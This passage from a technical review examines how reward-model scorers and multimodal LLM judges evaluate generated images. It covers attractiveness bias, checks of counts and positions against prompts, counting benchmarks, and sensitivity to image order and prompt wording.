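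Of the 40 attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with scores from HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). It ranked fourth for ImageReward (0.30). Squaring these correlations shows that the strength of the attractiveness edit accounts for almost half of the variation in HPSv2.1's scores on the edited images, but less than a tenth of that in ImageReward's. Correlations with other attributes also suggest a fairly conventional idea of beauty. PickScore's scores rose with youth (0.56), and HPSv2.1's fell as faces became chubbier (−0.58).

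CLIP again serves as a control. Attractiveness was not among its five strongest correlations, the weakest of which was −0.27. It was also not among the five strongest for an aesthetics predictor trained on ratings of single images. As in the test with unpolished pictures, the bias appears after training on people's choices between images. ImageReward's smaller bias may be due to the wording of its annotators' instructions, its different underlying model, or the separate ratings its annotators gave before ranking.

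When a language model wrote a separate caption for each face, the correlation fell for most scorers and vanished for ImageReward. An editing model may also change more than it is supposed to, for example by smoothing the skin or sharpening the picture, so Mannering and colleagues checked HPSv3 on two sets of unedited photographs with human labels for attractiveness. The correlation was 0.35 on both, lower than for the edited faces but clearly positive.

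The effect is weaker still on ordinary generated portraits. The researchers made 50,000 of them with five generators, using prompts that described the person but did not mention attractiveness. They then estimated attractiveness with a model trained on human ratings. Its correlation with HPSv3's score was 0.35 for images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and only 0.09 for images from the much newer FLUX.2. PickScore's correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.25. In normal use, attractiveness therefore accounts for at most about an eighth of the variation in a scorer's ratings of one generator's portraits. Even a bias this small can matter in a leaderboard or in training, because averaging does not remove it.

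Mannering and colleagues also propose a correction. If S is the original score and A the estimated attractiveness, the adjusted score is

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

where a fitting procedure chooses β₀ and β₁ so that the adjusted score reveals as little as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the original. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correction lowered the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09. The method needs about 1,000 images from each generator to set the two constants. It also depends on the model that estimates attractiveness, which agreed with human labels 81% of the time on one test set. And it is suitable only for prompts that do not mention attractiveness, since a user who asks for a beautiful face should get one.

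### Whether judges share the bias

GPT-5-Chat was the only judge in Guo and colleagues' test of unpolished pictures. It chose correctly in 85.3% of pairs, well above HPSv3 and about equal to PickScore, but below plain CLIP. Its errors are hard to interpret because the unpolished picture was nearly always the correct choice, so almost any error, even a careless one, would look like a preference for polish. Guo and colleagues' tables for the emotion test include no judge, and Mannering and colleagues tested only scorers on the edited faces.

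Most other studies of judges and beauty ask a different question. Li, Po and colleagues (2025), in *AesBiasBench*, examined whose taste a model's ratings resemble. They had 19 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rate 31,220 images as positive, normal or negative. They then compared the verdicts with those of 438 people grouped by gender, age and education. For a group g, the alignment score is

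AAS(g) = S(g) − S̄

where S(g) measures how similar the model's verdicts are to the group's, and S̄ is the average similarity over all groups of that type. The score is positive if the model is closer to that group than to the others.

On overall visual appeal, 17 of the 19 models agreed most with women, 17 with people aged 22 to 25, and 17 with university-educated people. The pattern changed when the instructions stated the viewer's identity. On the emotions an image evokes, 17 models agreed most with women when the instructions gave no identity, but 17 agreed most with men when they did.

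These counts show which group came first for each model but not by how much, and the lead may be small. They could also partly reflect group size, because a larger group of raters has a steadier average, which is easier for any model to match. *AesBiasBench* does make it doubtful that judges have a neutral standard of beauty. It doesn't show whether a judge will choose a beautiful image over one that fits the prompt, because its images were not generated and had no prompts.

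AI judges can rank faces by attractiveness much as people do while giving them higher scores. In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20 rated 102 photographs of faces that 2,513 people had also rated. On a scale from 1 to 7, people gave an average of 3.02, while the models' averages ranged from 4.41 for GPT-5.3 to 5.21 for Grok. Spearman correlations with the human ratings were 0.58 for Grok and 0.74 to 0.76 for the other models. The researchers work for a company that sells beauty advice, though the result does not obviously favour its business.

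A judge that gives every face a high mark would not be swayed by those marks when choosing between two images. Its ranking of faces matters more, because it can favour attractive faces only if it can distinguish them from other faces. But the question in the study was about attractiveness itself, and answering that correctly is not a bias. The judge would be biased only if attractiveness changed its answer to another question, such as which image is better made.

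*Beauty and the Bias* (2025) found that beautifying people's faces significantly shifted multimodal models' judgments about their jobs, traits and circumstances in an average of 83.8% of scenarios. A model that associates beauty with competence probably also associates it with image quality at least sometimes, but the study did not test image ratings. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025) tested something closer to image rating and found that edits to generated images can raise a judge's score.

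The best evidence against a general bias in judges comes from *ImagenWorld* (2026), a test of image generation and editing in which Gemini 2.5 Flash and three human annotators rated the same images. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini scored aesthetic quality on average only 0.01 lower than people did. It scored prompt matching 0.07 lower, so it was not generally lenient on images that ignored the prompt. It was 0.06 too lenient on visual defects such as garbled text. Its aesthetic scores also correlated slightly better with people's (rank correlation 0.62) than one annotator's scores did with those of the other two (0.55).

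These averages cover both attractive and plain images, so they could hide a tendency to overrate the attractive ones and underrate the plain ones. The judge also scored each criterion separately, which makes it harder for beauty to influence the score for matching the prompt. A judge that only picks the better of two images lacks this safeguard. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, GPT-4o's overall ratings correlated with its aesthetics ratings, but the same was true of people's ratings.

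Researchers have begun to measure judges' visual preferences more directly. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) repeatedly edit the lighting, background or composition of ordinary images, such as product photographs, and infer from a model's choices which changes make it more likely to select an image. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) uses thousands of paired choices to find what Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two other models treat as "beautiful", "cheap" or "attractive". Either method could reveal a preference for saturated colour or a glossy finish. To establish a bias in rating generated images, researchers would still have to test that preference with prompts that ask for something different, as Guo and colleagues did for the scorers.

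### Average taste or the user's request

People disagree about whether the scorers' behaviour is a fault. Ma and colleagues designed HPSv3 to capture human preferences, and most people do prefer a sharp, well-lit picture to a blurred one. When a prompt says nothing about style, average taste is a sensible guess at what its writer wants. A company choosing a generator for the general public has good reason to want a scorer that predicts what the public likes. Guo and colleagues concede that an average preference exists in a statistical sense, and they describe the results as a consequence of the scorers' objective, not a technical failure.

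Guo and colleagues' objection concerns prompts in which users explicitly state what they want. They regard an image generator as a tool, like Photoshop, whose user may have good reasons to want something ugly. Dadaist artists used ugliness to confront the horror of the First World War, and a picture meant as satire or a warning may need an angry or frightened face. If scorers penalise such pictures, generators trained on the scores will learn to replace them with prettier ones. Guo and colleagues call this "reversed alignment" because users end up adjusting to the preferences of a model that should follow theirs.

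They also draw on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which a simple number, such as a step count or a grade average, replaces the richer value it was supposed to measure. In their view, this happens when developers start aiming for high scores instead of good images.

Guo and colleagues reject the objection that the requested qualities are mostly technical flaws, which a quality score ought to penalise. They argue that only one of their 12 qualities, clarity, could count as a technical flaw, and that photographers also use blur on purpose. Emotion, brightness and realism are matters of style. This answer is convincing for the angry faces, but less so for prompts that a language model built from two to four randomly chosen faults, since few real users would ask for such combinations. The test is good at exposing the bias but gives little evidence of how often it affects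 ordinary users.

Another reply, that a default has to suit the majority, applies only when the user has not expressed a wish. Guo and colleagues do not object to polished pictures for plain prompts, and they point out that Nano Banana and GPT-Image can produce both conventional and deliberately unattractive images. Serving unusual requests therefore need not make the usual results worse.

The defence of average taste also assumes that the scorers measure it. HPSv3's annotators were not a cross-section of the public. About 89% were between 18 and 40, and to take part they had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time. The 95% confidence threshold then removed many disputed pairs. Tastes differ considerably, even for faces, where agreement is relatively high. In the data that Grandas and colleagues used, a typical person's ranking of the faces had a correlation of only 0.59 with the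 average of everyone else's, so even a perfect model of average taste would often be wrong about a particular person.

It is also unclear which picture the average person would choose when the prompt asks for a bad one. Guo and colleagues' labels record which picture fits the prompt, and someone can agree that the blurred picture fits and still prefer the clean one. HPSv3's 38.1% therefore shows that it often fails to reward the requested picture, but not that it fails to predict people's preferences. The defenders have no better evidence, because the training data probably contains few prompts for deliberately bad pictures, and HPSv3 scores such prompts using preferences learned from other requests. Researchers would need to show people these same pairs with the prompts and ask which picture they prefer.

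The critics have the stronger case when a prompt makes an explicit request. HPSv3 takes the prompt as an input, and its users expect the score to depend on it. If a scorer rates a colour picture above the black-and-white one the prompt asked for, it is working as an aesthetics predictor, which developers could have built without prompts.

The two sides differ less about remedies. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) found that a widely used aesthetics predictor gives its highest scores to realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits by western and Japanese artists, and calls for evaluation that allows for several standards of beauty. *HPSv3++* collected 212,000 preference labels that treat faithfulness to the text and aesthetic quality as separate dimensions. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* suggests using HPSv3 only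 to measure aesthetics, on the assumption that the images already match their prompts. A separate check of whether the image matches the prompt would deal with the colour picture of the hallway. It would not help with portraits, where both images can match the prompt perfectly and the more attractive face still tends to score higher.

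## Checking objects, counts, attributes and positions against the prompt

Whether a picture contains three apples is much less a matter of taste than whether it is beautiful, but raters still often get it wrong. They have more chances to err with a compositional prompt, which asks for several objects with given counts, attributes and positions, such as "three red apples to the left of a blue vase". *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026), a survey of image generators' mistakes, uses almost the same example of a prompt that is trivial for people but hard for generators.

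### One prompt and three kinds of rater

Suppose a prompt asks for three red apples to the left of a blue vase, and the generator draws four. PickScore and HPSv2, which are CLIP-based scorers, compare one embedding of the prompt with one of the image. The image contains apples, a vase, red and blue, so the two embeddings should be close, and the extra apple probably changes the image's embedding very little. Even three blue apples to the right of a red vase might score nearly as high, because CLIP tends not to capture how the words in a prompt fit together.

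CLIP learned from web captions, which contain few examples of counting. Vatsa and colleagues report that scenes with counts above five make up less than 2% of samples in popular image-caption data sets. Captions with words such as "no" or "without" make up about 0.6% of LAION-400M, a large web collection. A CLIP-based scorer is therefore also likely to have trouble with prompts such as "a vase with no flowers".

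VQAScore's question already contains the expected answer, so a model that recognises the apples, the vase and both colours may give "yes" a high probability without counting accurately. A score of 0.6 does not show whether the number, a colour or the position lowered it.

A judge such as GPT-5 can list what is in an image before rating it, but it may still miss an error because it miscounts objects, attaches a colour to the wrong object or confuses left and right. It may also see an error, such as four apples when the prompt asked for a different number, but give it too little weight and rate the image highly because it is attractive.

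Every extra requirement adds another chance of a mistake. Once the objects are there, the apple prompt has four requirements: the number of apples, their colour, the vase's colour and the position. If a judge checks each with 90% accuracy and its errors are independent, the chance that it checks all four correctly is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

or 66%. For a prompt with 20 requirements, it is only 12%.

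If the judge accepts an image only when every check passes, these errors lead it to misjudge good images more often than bad ones. It wrongly rejects a fully correct image about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). It wrongly accepts an image with one fault only about 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.9³), because it has to miss that fault and get the other three checks right.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. With 90% accuracy on each check, the chance of getting all four right could be as low as 60%, if no image causes more than one error, or as high as 90%, if all the errors fall on the same images. A cluttered picture makes every check harder, so errors tend to fall on the same images, which pushes the figure up. Vatsa and colleagues describe the reverse for generators, where meeting one requirement can interfere with meeting another. In their illustration, a generator that handles counts, positions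 and absences correctly 70% of the time each would get all three right 34% of the time if successes were independent, but does so only about 20% of the time.

### VQAScore on GenAI-Bench and in later tests

The best evidence for VQAScore comes from *GenAI-Bench* (2024), which is separate from the GenAI Arena pairs of the same name. Professional designers supplied its 1,600 prompts. About half involve only objects, scenes, attributes and relations, and the rest add harder elements such as counting, comparison or negation. Three paid annotators rated how well each image matched its prompt from 1 to 5, and they agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72). DALL-E 3, the best of the six image generators, averaged 4.3 on the simpler prompts and 3.4 on the harder ones.

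The table shows how well five scorers agreed with these marks.

| Scorer | Agreement over all pairs of images (%) | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 64.1 | 0.499 |
| PickScore | 57.1 | 0.354 |
| ImageReward | 56.6 | 0.350 |
| CLIPScore | 50.8 | 0.164 |
| HPSv2 | 49.6 | 0.139 |

The agreement figures differ from the usual pairwise accuracy because they compare every image with every other, including images for different prompts, and require a scorer to reproduce ties in the human marks. Comparing images across prompts puts the preference-trained scorers at a disadvantage, since nothing in their training makes scores comparable between prompts. VQAScore returns a probability, which should mean roughly the same thing for any prompt.

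A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing images made for the same prompt. Each scorer picked the best of three to nine images from DALL-E 3 or SDXL. VQAScore's picks raised the average human rating by 0.2 to 0.3 points, two to three times the gain from PickScore, HPSv2 or ImageReward. CLIPScore's picks often left the average rating unchanged or lowered it.

Lin and colleagues tested VQAScore on Winoground and EqBen, two sets of images with easily confused captions. It beat two methods that asked GPT-4V for a score, one of which was VIEScore. Part of this advantage may come from VQAScore's finer scale, which produces fewer ties.

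Lin and colleagues' Winoground results also show that the older scorers depend little on a caption's wording. Each item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. One measure counts an item as solved only if the right image scores higher for both captions. People solve 88.5% of the items and random guessing would solve 25%, but ImageReward solved 15.3%, PickScore 12.5% and HPSv2 7.8%. The scorers probably fall so far below chance because they often score the same image higher for both captions, which makes them right for one and wrong for the other. Ordinary CLIP solved 11.5%, so PickScore and HPSv2 probably inherited most of this weakness from CLIP rather than learning it from people's preferences.

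Newer models now outperform CLIP-FlanT5, the original model behind VQAScore. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that CLIP-FlanT5 separated generators less clearly than GPT-4o did, though the trends agreed. *GenAI-Bench* notes that users can also run VQAScore with GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5. A newer model may help with small visual details, which *GenAI-Bench* lists as a weakness of VQAScore.

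### A test of positions alone

GenAI-Bench mixes many kinds of requirement, while *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests only positions, using 365 pairs of images. GPT-5 wrote prompts that place several objects in a scene, then changed one to three of the positions. In an example from the paper's training data, made the same way, the original prompt puts a frying pan on the left burner of a stove and a kettle on the right, and the altered prompt swaps them.

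The same generator made both images in each pair, so they had a similar style and quality. The researchers used Qwen-Image, HunyuanImage-2.1 and Seedream 4.0, all of which follow prompts well. People then reviewed every pair. Each rater had to choose the image that matched the original prompt. The judges received every pair in both orders.

The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Rater | Kind | One position changed | Two or three changed | All pairs |
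|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | judge | 93.3 | 96.8 | 95.1 |
| GPT-5 | judge | 85.5 | 92.4 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | judge, open | 71.1 | 81.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | judge, open | 64.4 | 72.4 | 68.5 |
| HPSv3 | scorer | 60.6 | 69.7 | 65.2 |
| UnifiedReward | preference-trained model | 58.3 | 62.7 | 60.5 |
| VQAScore | scorer | 56.7 | 63.8 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | judge, open | 57.2 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
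| PickScore | scorer | 46.1 | 55.1 | 50.9 |
| ImageReward | scorer | 43.9 | 51.3 | 47.9 |
| HPSv2.1 | scorer | 43.3 | 49.1 | 46.3 |

With 365 pairs, results near 50% have a margin of error of about five points, so PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2.1 did no better than guessing. This may be partly because some example prompts exceed 70 words, which is more than the version of CLIP used in HPSv2 can process.

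VQAScore and HPSv3 did better than guessing but chose the wrong image in more than a third of the pairs. VQAScore did no better here than HPSv3, even though HPSv3's training put less emphasis on the prompt. HPSv3's newer underlying model may have compensated for that weaker emphasis.

The two commercial judges did far better. GPT-4o had scored 75.2% on a simpler test of left, right, above and below, though it had to assess each image on its own. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each agreed with people's overall preference on only 70.5% of pairs. Misread positions therefore probably cause only a small part of that disagreement, unless positions are much harder to judge in those images.

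The results also bear on whether a judge's errors are independent. If GPT-5 notices a single changed position with probability p and otherwise guesses, its 85.5% accuracy implies that p is about 0.71. With two changed positions and independent errors, it would miss both only 8% of the time and score about 96%. It scored 92.4% on pairs with two or three changes. The difference is within the margin of error, but is consistent with some scenes being hard to read throughout.

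### FineGRAIN's 27 kinds of failure

*FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) has 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 kinds of failure, including wrong counts, colours, shapes, textures, positions and sizes, as well as unreadable text, distorted bodies, ignored negation and impossible physics. Five generators, FLUX and four versions of Stable Diffusion, made an image for every prompt, and a person marked whether each image contained the failure its prompt was meant to provoke.

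The automatic rater works in three steps. For a prompt with two apples and three bananas, the language model Llama 3 first writes a neutral question, such as "How many apples are there?" Molmo-72B, an open vision-language model, answers it from the image. Llama 3 then compares the answer with the prompt to determine whether the image failed. In the comparison with VQAScore, an image counts as correct if its VQAScore is at least 0.9.

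On average, FineGRAIN agreed with the human verdicts 67.4% of the time and VQAScore 57.7%, but agreement varied widely between kinds of failure. The table shows the results that Hayes and colleagues describe next to the share of images that people accepted, averaged over the five generators.

| Kind of requirement | Images people accepted (%) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Colours of objects | 84.0 | VQAScore 84% |
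| Short text | 31.2 | VQAScore below 30% |
| Long text | 0 | VQAScore below 30%, FineGRAIN near human level |
| Counts | 0 | FineGRAIN near human level |
| Surreal scenes | 31.2 | FineGRAIN below 50% |
| All 27 kinds | 33.4 | VQAScore 57.7%, FineGRAIN 67.4% |

Some of the results are much less impressive when compared with the middle column. VQAScore's best result, 84% on colours, is exactly what a rater would get by accepting every image. FineGRAIN's near-human result on counts does not prove that it can count, because every image in that category was wrong and a rater that rejected everything would always have been right. Such a rater would also agree with people on 66.6% of all images, about the same as FineGRAIN's 67.4%.

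This comparison assumes that the averages cover all the images. Hayes and colleagues describe keeping only prompts on which at least one generator succeeded and at least one failed. That filter would have removed every prompt for counts and long text, yet they report results for both. If the averages come from filtered prompts, a rater that always gave the same answer would probably do worse, and FineGRAIN's 67.4% would be better evidence of skill.

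Every image in the long-text test was wrong, so agreement below 30% means that VQAScore accepted more than 70% of them. It was too lenient, at least with the threshold at 0.9. A higher threshold would reject more of these images but also more correct ones.

Including the prompt in the question may explain some of this leniency. When Hayes and colleagues also gave the vision-language model the original prompt, it did worse on some kinds of failure and was more likely to confirm that the image was right. VQAScore always includes the prompt in its question. The models also tended to overlook distorted bodies and sometimes explained them as optical illusions.

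In one example, the prompt describes a person hitting a drum that has sand on it, so the sand should fly up. Only one of five images showed this. FineGRAIN accepted that image and rejected the others. VQAScore gave the correct image 0.909 but scored two of the wrong ones higher, at 0.954 and 0.967, and CLIPScore ranked the correct image last. The prompt does not state that the sand should fly up, so a rater has to infer it. A model that checks only for a person, a drum and sand will find all three in a wrong image.

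### Why models miscount and mix up objects

*Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests counting with almost everything else removed. Its benchmark, VLMCountBench, uses white images with black outlines of triangles, circles and squares, all the same size and never overlapping. An image contains one, two or three kinds of shape, with between 1 and 20 of each. The model has to state how many there are of each kind, rather than confirm a count given in a prompt, and the images are too plain for attractiveness to affect its answer.

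The table gives the share of exactly correct counts for selected models.

| Model | One kind of shape (%) | Two kinds (%) | Three kinds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60 | 56 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 54 | 30 |
| GLM-4.5V | 56 | 49 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 39 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26 | 21 | 22 |

The paper concludes that models count reliably when there is only one kind of shape, but even the best model was wrong 40% of the time. Most of the errors were small. With one kind of shape, Qwen2.5's counts were off by an average of 4% and GPT-4o's by 7%. A model that counts 14 circles when there are 15 is useful for many purposes, but it can't be relied on to check whether an image matches a prompt that asks for exactly 15.

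The results for mixtures are worse than they look, because accuracy is calculated separately for each kind of shape. If errors were independent, Qwen2.5 would get all three counts in an image right only 0.45³ ≈ 9% of the time. Crowding may also contribute to the decline, since images with three kinds of shape contain about three times as many shapes on average. Keeping the total number of shapes constant would separate the effects of mixing and crowding.

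Instructions to count more carefully did not help. Most models did slightly worse when asked to count the left half of the image, then the right half, and add the results. They did much worse when told to count one kind of shape at a time, but this comparison may be unfair because the baseline figures are identical to those for images with one kind of shape, and counting by kind makes sense only when an image has several.

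VLMCountBench probably overstates the difficulty of checking "three red apples". Its counts go up to 20, the models had to answer without first reasoning in writing, and the newest models tested date from 2025. But real pictures add other difficulties, such as apples that partly hide one another. Object detectors, which some automatic tests use instead of a judge, also have trouble with such pictures. Tang and colleagues found that GenEval, one such test, often gave wrong verdicts when objects overlapped, while newer vision-language models could give the right ones.

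*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for errors with mixtures. A model has to track which colour belongs to which shape, which psychologists call the binding problem. The researchers found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B represents a green T partly as "green" and partly as "T", so this representation overlaps with those of a green L and a red T. When asked to find the green T among many letters, the model directed most of its attention to letters that shared the T's colour or shape. A picture of red and green apples beside a red vase creates the same problem, since a judge counting the red apples must exclude both the green apples and the vase.

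People deal with this by looking at one object at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained one version of the model to do something similar, writing down each object's coordinates, shape and colour before giving a total, and another to answer immediately. Both learned from images with up to 10 objects. On images with 11 to 15, the version that listed each object first still counted well, while the other's accuracy fell to zero. Listing the objects also helped with photographs, but there both versions struggled even with numbers of objects they had seen in training.

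### Newer judges compared with human scoring

*GenPuzzle* (Zhao, Song and Wang, 2026) provides more recent evidence of what judges can check. A generator receives an image of a puzzle, such as a maze, a Sudoku grid or an equation made of matchsticks, and must return an image of the solution. Small details can make a solution wrong, as when a path through a maze crosses a wall at one point, or a matchstick equation is true but uses the wrong number of sticks.

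Zhao and colleagues collected solutions to 2,005 puzzles from each of three generators. People and three judges scored the solutions from 0 to 100 using the same criteria.

| Judge | Average difference from human scores | Average excess over human scores | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.68 | 2.78 | 0.912 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.37 | 3.52 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3-VL | 23.55 | 18.95 | 0.435 |

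All three judges gave higher scores than people did on average. Qwen3-VL had by far the largest excess, at about 19 points, which is very large given that people gave the three generators overall scores of only 26 to 38. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the generators in the same order as people did.

These figures compare each generator's average scores on 12 types of puzzle, not scores for single images. If Gemini wrongly accepted ten mazes and wrongly rejected ten others, its average would still match the human one. The judges also had help rarely available for ordinary images, including a correct solution and detailed scoring rules. For Sudoku and one other type of grid puzzle, a program checked whether the grid followed the rules after it was copied out as text.

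GenPuzzle and the test of positions together suggest that the best judges can now reliably compare the positions of everyday objects in two images. With clear criteria and a reference solution, they can also estimate a generator's average performance. Their checks of single images are less dependable. Zhao and colleagues warn that judges may still misread small symbols, thin paths and ambiguous marks, and refer unclear cases to people. Neither study measures how accurately the newest judges count objects in ordinary pictures.

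### Missing an error or giving it too little weight

If a prompt asks for three apples, a judge that prefers an attractive picture of four to a dull picture of three may have miscounted, or it may have counted correctly and let beauty outweigh the error. Suppose it gives the attractive picture 6 for matching the prompt and 9 for beauty, and the dull one 10 and 4. If it averages the scores, the attractive picture wins by 7.5 to 7. More accurate vision would not change this result, but an instruction to put the prompt first might.

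Researchers can separate the two causes by asking about the same image twice. They first ask how many apples there are, without revealing the number in the image prompt, and then ask for a verdict. If the judge answers "four" and still prefers that image to the correct one, it has given the error too little weight. In a similar case, GPT-4o described the black cat as sitting in its caption but still gave the image 9 for "standing on".

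VLMCountBench tests only perception, because the models don't have to choose the better image. FineGRAIN also focuses on perception, because it uses a neutral question and gives a verdict on one named fault, which leaves little room for an image's beauty to affect the result. Some of its errors could still arise when Llama 3 compares the answer with the prompt.

Differences in beauty should also have little effect on judgments of Tang and colleagues' pairs, because the same generator made both images. GPT-5's remaining errors therefore probably come from misrecognizing what the images show. The results for PickScore and ImageReward are harder to interpret, because a scorer that detected positions but gave them very little weight would also score close to 50%. Accidental differences between the two images would usually decide its choice.

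Tests that record only a final score or choice cannot show why a scorer made an error. On GenAI-Bench, a scorer loses accuracy in the same way whether it misses a fourth apple or detects it but gives more weight to the picture's beauty.

Preference-trained scorers probably give such errors too little weight, at least some of the time. They learn from people's choices, and Vatsa and colleagues note that people often prefer attractive images that get the composition wrong. The test with deliberately unpolished pictures supports this, because BLIP identified the requested picture much more often than ImageReward, a modified BLIP, did. But that test concerned style and mood, and a model that recognises a blurred picture may still be unable to count objects.

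A model may also encode a detail without using it in its verdict. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the right image in only 60.2% of Tang and colleagues' pairs. They then trained it on 80,000 pairs made in the same way to produce a scorer called SpatialScore, which reached 95.8%. The training method, LoRA, adds a small number of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The original model therefore probably already encoded much of the layout, although training may also have improved what it could detect. A version built on a 3-billion-parameter model reached 89.1%, about the same as GPT-5.

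## Image order, rating scale, added text and other things that should not change the verdict

A judge may also change its verdict because of things that should not affect it, such as which of two images comes first, whether the judge answers in words or numbers, or whether a picture has a black border. Some of these have large effects.

### Image order

*MJ-Bench* tested three open judges on prompt faithfulness, showing the better image first in one run and second in another. InternVL-Chat-V1.5 was right on 75.8% of pairs when the better image came first and on 34.8% when it came second. Qwen-VL-Chat had the opposite bias, with 31.1% when the better image came first and 73.0% when it came second. InternVL's verdict must have depended on the order in at least 41% of pairs, the difference between its two figures. Averaging over both orders gives 55.3% for InternVL and 52.1% for Qwen, which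 suggests weak judges but hides how strongly position affected them.

The third judge, Idefics2-8B, scored 32.6% in both orders, and *MJ-Bench* describes it as the most consistent. But it could have been right about different pairs in each order. On the safety pairs, its accuracy rose from 13.7% to 32.6% when the better image moved to second place.

The figures for newer judges come from image editing, where the judge compares two edits of the same picture made from the same instruction. *EditReward* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 55.28% of the time when the better image was on the left and 50.16% when it was on the right. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) showed five judges 616 pairs of edited images in both orders. The table gives the share of pairs on which each judge's preference stayed the same.

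| Judge | Same preference after the swap (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80 |
| GPT-4o, with VIEScore's criteria | 69 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 35 |

Swapping the order of the two images reversed 60.9% of Qwen3.5-Plus's decisions, while repeating the same question reversed only 10.5%, so random variation explains little of the effect. These rates may be somewhat higher than they would be for ordinary generated images, because two edits of one picture tend to look alike and position probably matters most when a judge sees little difference.

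The standard remedy is to ask twice, swapping the images, and average the results. Suppose order decides 30% of a judge's verdicts, and it is right on 80% of the other pairs. On the order-sensitive pairs it is right once and wrong once, so its average accuracy is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

or 71%. Averaging prevents a generator from gaining an advantage because its images always appear first, but the judge still provides no information about the 30%. A stricter rule keeps a winner only if both orders agree. In the example, this gives 80% accuracy but leaves 30% of pairs undecided. Huang and colleagues point out that the rule filters out unstable verdicts without resolving them, and that Qwen3.5-Plus loses the most pairs.

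Showing each pair once in random order requires half as many judgments as showing it in both orders. This is adequate for comparing generators over hundreds of pairs, but not for deciding which of two particular images is better.

ImageReward, PickScore, the HPS series and VQAScore score each image separately, so they cannot have position bias. Neither can a judge that rates one image at a time.

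### Rating scale and wording

*MJ-Bench* also compared six scales for rating prompt faithfulness. Four were numeric, running from 0 to 1, 5, 10 or 100. The other two used five or ten verbal grades, and the five-grade scale ran from "Extremely Poor" to "Outstanding". According to the abstract, judges generally give more accurate and stable ratings in words than in numbers.

The detailed results offer little support for this. The four commercial judges averaged 63.0% accuracy on the scale from 0 to 10 but only 56.0% on the five-grade verbal scale. Gemini Ultra's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 51.4%. The 11 open judges averaged about 28% on both scales, although they did worse on the other numeric scales. These figures count ties as errors, which penalises scales with few grades because two images are more likely to receive the same grade.

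InternVL's accuracy was 75.8% on the scale from 0 to 10 but no more than 35.3% on any other numeric scale. Its accuracy was also 75.8% when the better image came first, so the apparent advantage of the scale from 0 to 10 may be position bias.

The wording of the instruction can matter more than the scale. Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues wrote 100 instructions that ask for the same judgment in different words for *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (2025). They tested GPT-4o on about 14,400 pairs from HPSv2's test set. GPT-4o agreed with people 66.7% of the time on average when given one randomly chosen instruction, and 81.2% of the time when given the best of ten, selected using 20 labelled pairs.

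Slyman and colleagues mainly wanted to improve calibration, the match between a judge's stated confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated judge is right on about 90% of the pairs where its stated confidence is 90%. Developers can then accept its confident verdicts and send the doubtful ones to people. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

Their method combines the answers to several instructions. It sorts images into groups by their CLIP embeddings, so that landscapes might form one group and science-fiction scenes another. It then uses a few labelled pairs to learn which instructions work best for each group. For a new input x, the probability of verdict y is

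p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) Σ_a w_za p(y | x, a)

where p(y | x, a) is the judge's probability under instruction a, w_za is the weight of that instruction in image group z, and p(z | x) measures how well the input fits the group. The training objective rewards weights that make the labelled answers likely. It also discourages putting all the weight on one instruction, which would be risky with so few labels.

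The table shows results with ten instructions and 20 labelled pairs. The last column comes from a separate test in which images of different people share the same description of a job or field of study. Neither image should be preferable, so the ideal confidence is 50%.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) | Confidence with no right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random instruction | 66.7 | 26.0 | 83.9 |
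| Best single instruction | 81.2 | 12.7 | 83.1 |
| Plain average | 80.4 | 14.2 | 65.6 |
| Weighted, same weights for all images | 81.0 | 11.4 | 71.5 |
| Weighted by image group | 82.0 | 9.1 | 70.5 |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from plain averaging across wordings, which needs no labelled pairs. Weighting by image group mainly improves calibration. Repeating a single wording hardly helped in Hu and colleagues' test, so the variety of wordings probably matters. The accuracies are less impressive than they look because many pairs in HPSv2's test set can be decided without reading the prompt. All the methods remain overconfident when neither image is better.

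### Added text, boxes, borders and beauty filters

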